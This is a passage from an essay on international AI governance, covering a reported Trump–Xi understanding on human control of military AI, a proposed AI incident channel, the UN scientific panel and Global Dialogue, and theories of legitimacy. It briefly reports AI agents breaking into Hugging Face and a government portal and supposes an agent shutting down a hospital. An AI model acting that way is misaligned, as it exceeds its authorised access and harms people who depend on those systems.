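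Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This could be their most important agreement on AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained which operations count as major. An army could also claim to comply if an officer looked at a computer's list of targets for two seconds before approving it.

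### What an incident channel can do

A channel for reporting incidents is useful because an AI agent can do something that looks like an attack by a government. Suppose an agent run by an American company accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials may think the United States did it deliberately, and retaliate. Retaliation would hurt both governments, so each has a reason to warn the other even though nobody can force it to. Warnings are therefore easier to agree on than limits on the pace of development, where each government might gain by cheating.

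The other side must also believe the warning. The United States would call the incident an accident whether it was one or not, so China would want to see records of the agent's instructions and actions. Those records might reveal how the model works or which other systems the agent had entered. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel will last only if the governments can protect sensitive information. He adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The four promises in the White House accord do not include reporting to the government, so American officials may have nothing to pass on unless a company chooses to tell them.

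### When two powers write rules for everyone

Great powers can turn an agreement between themselves into a rule for others. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members never to acquire any. Other governments won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states joined. The treaty has probably prevented some countries from building nuclear weapons, but the five still have theirs, and the other members cannot make them disarm.

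A similar treaty on AI might forbid new developers from training models above a certain size while letting the leading American and Chinese companies continue under supervision. This could improve safety because governments would have fewer companies to watch. It would also make permanent the dependence on a few suppliers that already worries countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Republicans need not reject such a treaty, but they should want the countries that give something up to help write it and to be able to penalize the great powers for breaking their commitments.

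Trump and Xi show little sign of planning a treaty of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of their September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The two governments also disagree about who should make global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", whereas China wants the UN to have the central role.

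### The UN's panel of scientists

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI, so the understanding reached in Shenzhen is outside their remit. The panel must write an annual report for governments that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI without prescribing policy.

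The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two can have the same nationality or employer, which prevents Americans and Chinese from filling most of the seats. The UN Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said the UN was overreaching its mandate.

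Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, but the resolution gives them no such power over the AI panel, whose scientists can publish what they conclude. However, the panel cannot demand documents from companies, so it has to rely mainly on what companies and other researchers have already made public. An auditor working under the White House accord may see a company's internal tests, but only on terms the company accepts.

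### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Many of the governments had few alternatives, since 118 countries are excluded from existing international AI initiatives (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

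They also explain that the Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format" in which participants compare policies and discuss the panel's report but do not draft treaties. The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing UN bodies.

The president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. They invited governments and other organisations to volunteer to help chair discussions on four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. A charity or company could help lead a discussion, but the themes were already fixed. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the opening morning included an hour for the panel's report, two hours for governments and one hour for a session with other participants. If 1,000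 organisations had shared that last hour equally, each would have had less than four seconds, so someone had to choose the speakers. This is the kind of power over critics that worries Bohman.

The main result was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Its recurring themes included human rights, the protection of children, and more computing power, data and skills for developing countries. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that the first two meetings prepare a "roadmap" for governments to negotiate, with separate agreements on subjects such as testing advanced models and sharing computing power. This is a sensible way to get from discussion to rules, but governments would have to negotiate the roadmap outside the Dialogue or change the Dialogue's mandate.

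### Objections from the global South

Many civil-society groups in the global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, think AI governance has concentrated on the wrong problem. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay 2026) sets out the conclusions of a meeting that several of these groups held in New Delhi in February 2026. The groups object that institutions in rich countries rely on voluntary codes and ethical principles and focus on particular dangerous uses of AI, while a few companies gain control of the chips, data and cloud services that everyone needs. They want enforceable competition rules, fair access to these resources, and minimum labour and environmental standards.

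They are right that voluntary promises do not reduce this dependence. A Kenyan hospital with only one possible supplier is just as dependent on it if the supplier's board has a safety committee. They are less convincing when they describe the risks that concern AI safety researchers as often speculative. Within months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and countries with small cybersecurity agencies have more to fear from such incidents than the United States does.

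Developing countries raised similar concerns in Geneva. The South Centre, an organisation of their governments, asked for funding and measurable progress in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The day after the Dialogue, 180 people from campaign groups, universities, companies and the UN met in the same city to discuss how to get human rights into the process, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Bohman expects publics to form across borders in much this way. But taking part in person required travel to Geneva, which is hardest for people with the least money.

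### Where does each body get its authority?

In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) ask what global AI governance should control, who should have a say, and how it should come about. They think people affected by AI should be able to influence its regulation, and that control by powerful states and companies may entrench existing inequalities. They also argue that legitimate governance requires both effectiveness and robust law, so neither the White House accord nor the Geneva summary would satisfy them.

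Normative legitimacy concerns whether an institution deserves its authority, while sociological legitimacy concerns whether people believe that it does. An institution can have one without the other. The accord's signatories promised that their four steps would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". If the audits turn out to be poor, a public that trusts them will be worse off than a suspicious one, because it will put less pressure on Congress to pass a law.

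Erman and Furendal also use the idea of a "chain of legitimacy". One way to apply it is to trace an institution's authority back to see whether it reaches the people affected. Under the accord, an auditor gets its authority from a company, which answers to its shareholders, so the chain never reaches the public. The UN's scientists get theirs from the General Assembly, where governments vote, and many of those governments answer to voters. This chain is very long but complete for a Kenyan, while for someone in a country without free elections it ends with the government.

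Stronger law would not be enough if the wrong people wrote it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding law, but two governments wrote the first draft and most of its members could only ask for changes. Erman and Furendal's question about who should have a say therefore matters as much as their preference for law over voluntary standards.

### A hospital in Nairobi

Suppose the American company's agent had shut down a hospital in Nairobi instead of one in Shanghai. The five questions then have these answers:

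| Question | Great-power agreements | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who could interfere, and at what cost? | The company, which would break a promise that carries no penalty | The company, which would face criticism but no penalty |
| Could Kenya stop it? | No, because Kenya is not a party | Not through the UN, though it could look for allies there |
| Is Kenya's government answerable to the patients? | Yes, through elections, but it has no part in the talks | Yes, and it can speak for them |
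| Could the patients bring the matter themselves? | No | They could ask for a hearing, but nobody would have to decide |
| What checks those who do the checking? | Company boards, American voters and Congress, and very little in China | The General Assembly, which approves the panel's members |

The UN route serves Kenya somewhat better on almost every question, but only the company and the American government could obtain the agent's records and order changes to the model. Kenya would first need to know what had happened. The United States and China could help by promising to warn any country harmed by one of their companies' systems. This would take little extra work, since they would need to collect the same information to warn each other. Kenya would still have to trust them to keep that promise, but it would at least have grounds for complaint if they broke it.

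### A forum for common reasons

The Dialogue resembles the forums in which Pettit expects common global reasons to develop. When Trump signed the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. That argument may appeal to American voters, but it gives Kenya no reason to help the United States win. An American delegate who wanted Kenya's support would have to talk about safety or shared benefits, and other delegates could then ask her government to act on what she had said.

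China has already accepted some of this language. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that is good for everyone, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Smaller countries could cite this statement when asking China to report on those talks to the UN. The scientific panel also helps, because a government will find it harder to dismiss a danger that independent experts from many countries have described.

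But a strong state may not mind losing the argument. The United States was almost alone in voting against the panel's members, and it seems to have suffered very few consequences. The governments that approved them include many of the AI companies' best customers, so they could do more by buying and regulating together. They could plan this in the Dialogue, but they would have to carry it out elsewhere.

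### What would parliaments control?

Bellamy would find little for a national parliament to do, because there is no negotiating position to approve and no agreement to reject. Yet the discussions can acquire authority later. A minister may support an idea in Geneva, the co-chairs may record it as a point on which governments are converging, and officials may then present it at home as an international consensus, although no parliament has debated it.

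Parliaments can prevent this without the UN's permission. They could debate the panel's report each year, tell ministers what to argue at the next Dialogue, and question them when they return. This would be easiest in countries that already have a committee like Denmark's. Many smaller parliaments would need expert help to understand the report, and paying for that help would be a good use of some of the money developing countries have asked for.

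The talks between the United States and China are much worse by Bellamy's standard. Americans heard about the military understanding in a television interview, and Congress has no published text it can use to hold the president to it. China's legislature has no real control over its government. Bellamy's association of democracies cannot simply admit China, but his model still partly applies to the American side. The president could put what he agrees to in writing and submit it to Congress, in confidence where necessary.

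### What Bohman would have to add

The thousand organisations in Geneva could make submissions and sometimes speak. By Bohman's standard, this was consultation rather than democratic power, because they could not require governments to debate anything.

The General Assembly could change this by amending the resolution. It might require the Dialogue to take up any proposal with a million supporters from at least 20 countries, and any complaint from people with good evidence that an AI system had harmed them. The panel would examine the evidence, and the governments present would have to debate the proposal or complaint and vote on a public reply. The patients in Nairobi could then start deliberation without first persuading Kenya's foreign ministry. So could people living under an authoritarian government, if they could sign safely. To reach the democratic minimum, people would also need to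 be able to question the Dialogue's own terms, such as its exclusion of military AI or the rules on who may speak.

These powers still would not give them decisional status, because the Dialogue's replies would bind nobody. A proposal would have effect only if an institution with power over companies had to act on it. The United States and China would probably refuse that duty, but other governments could act without them. Those that voted for the panel could promise to put every proposal the Dialogue supported before their own parliaments, which could then reject it or make it law for every company that does business in the country.
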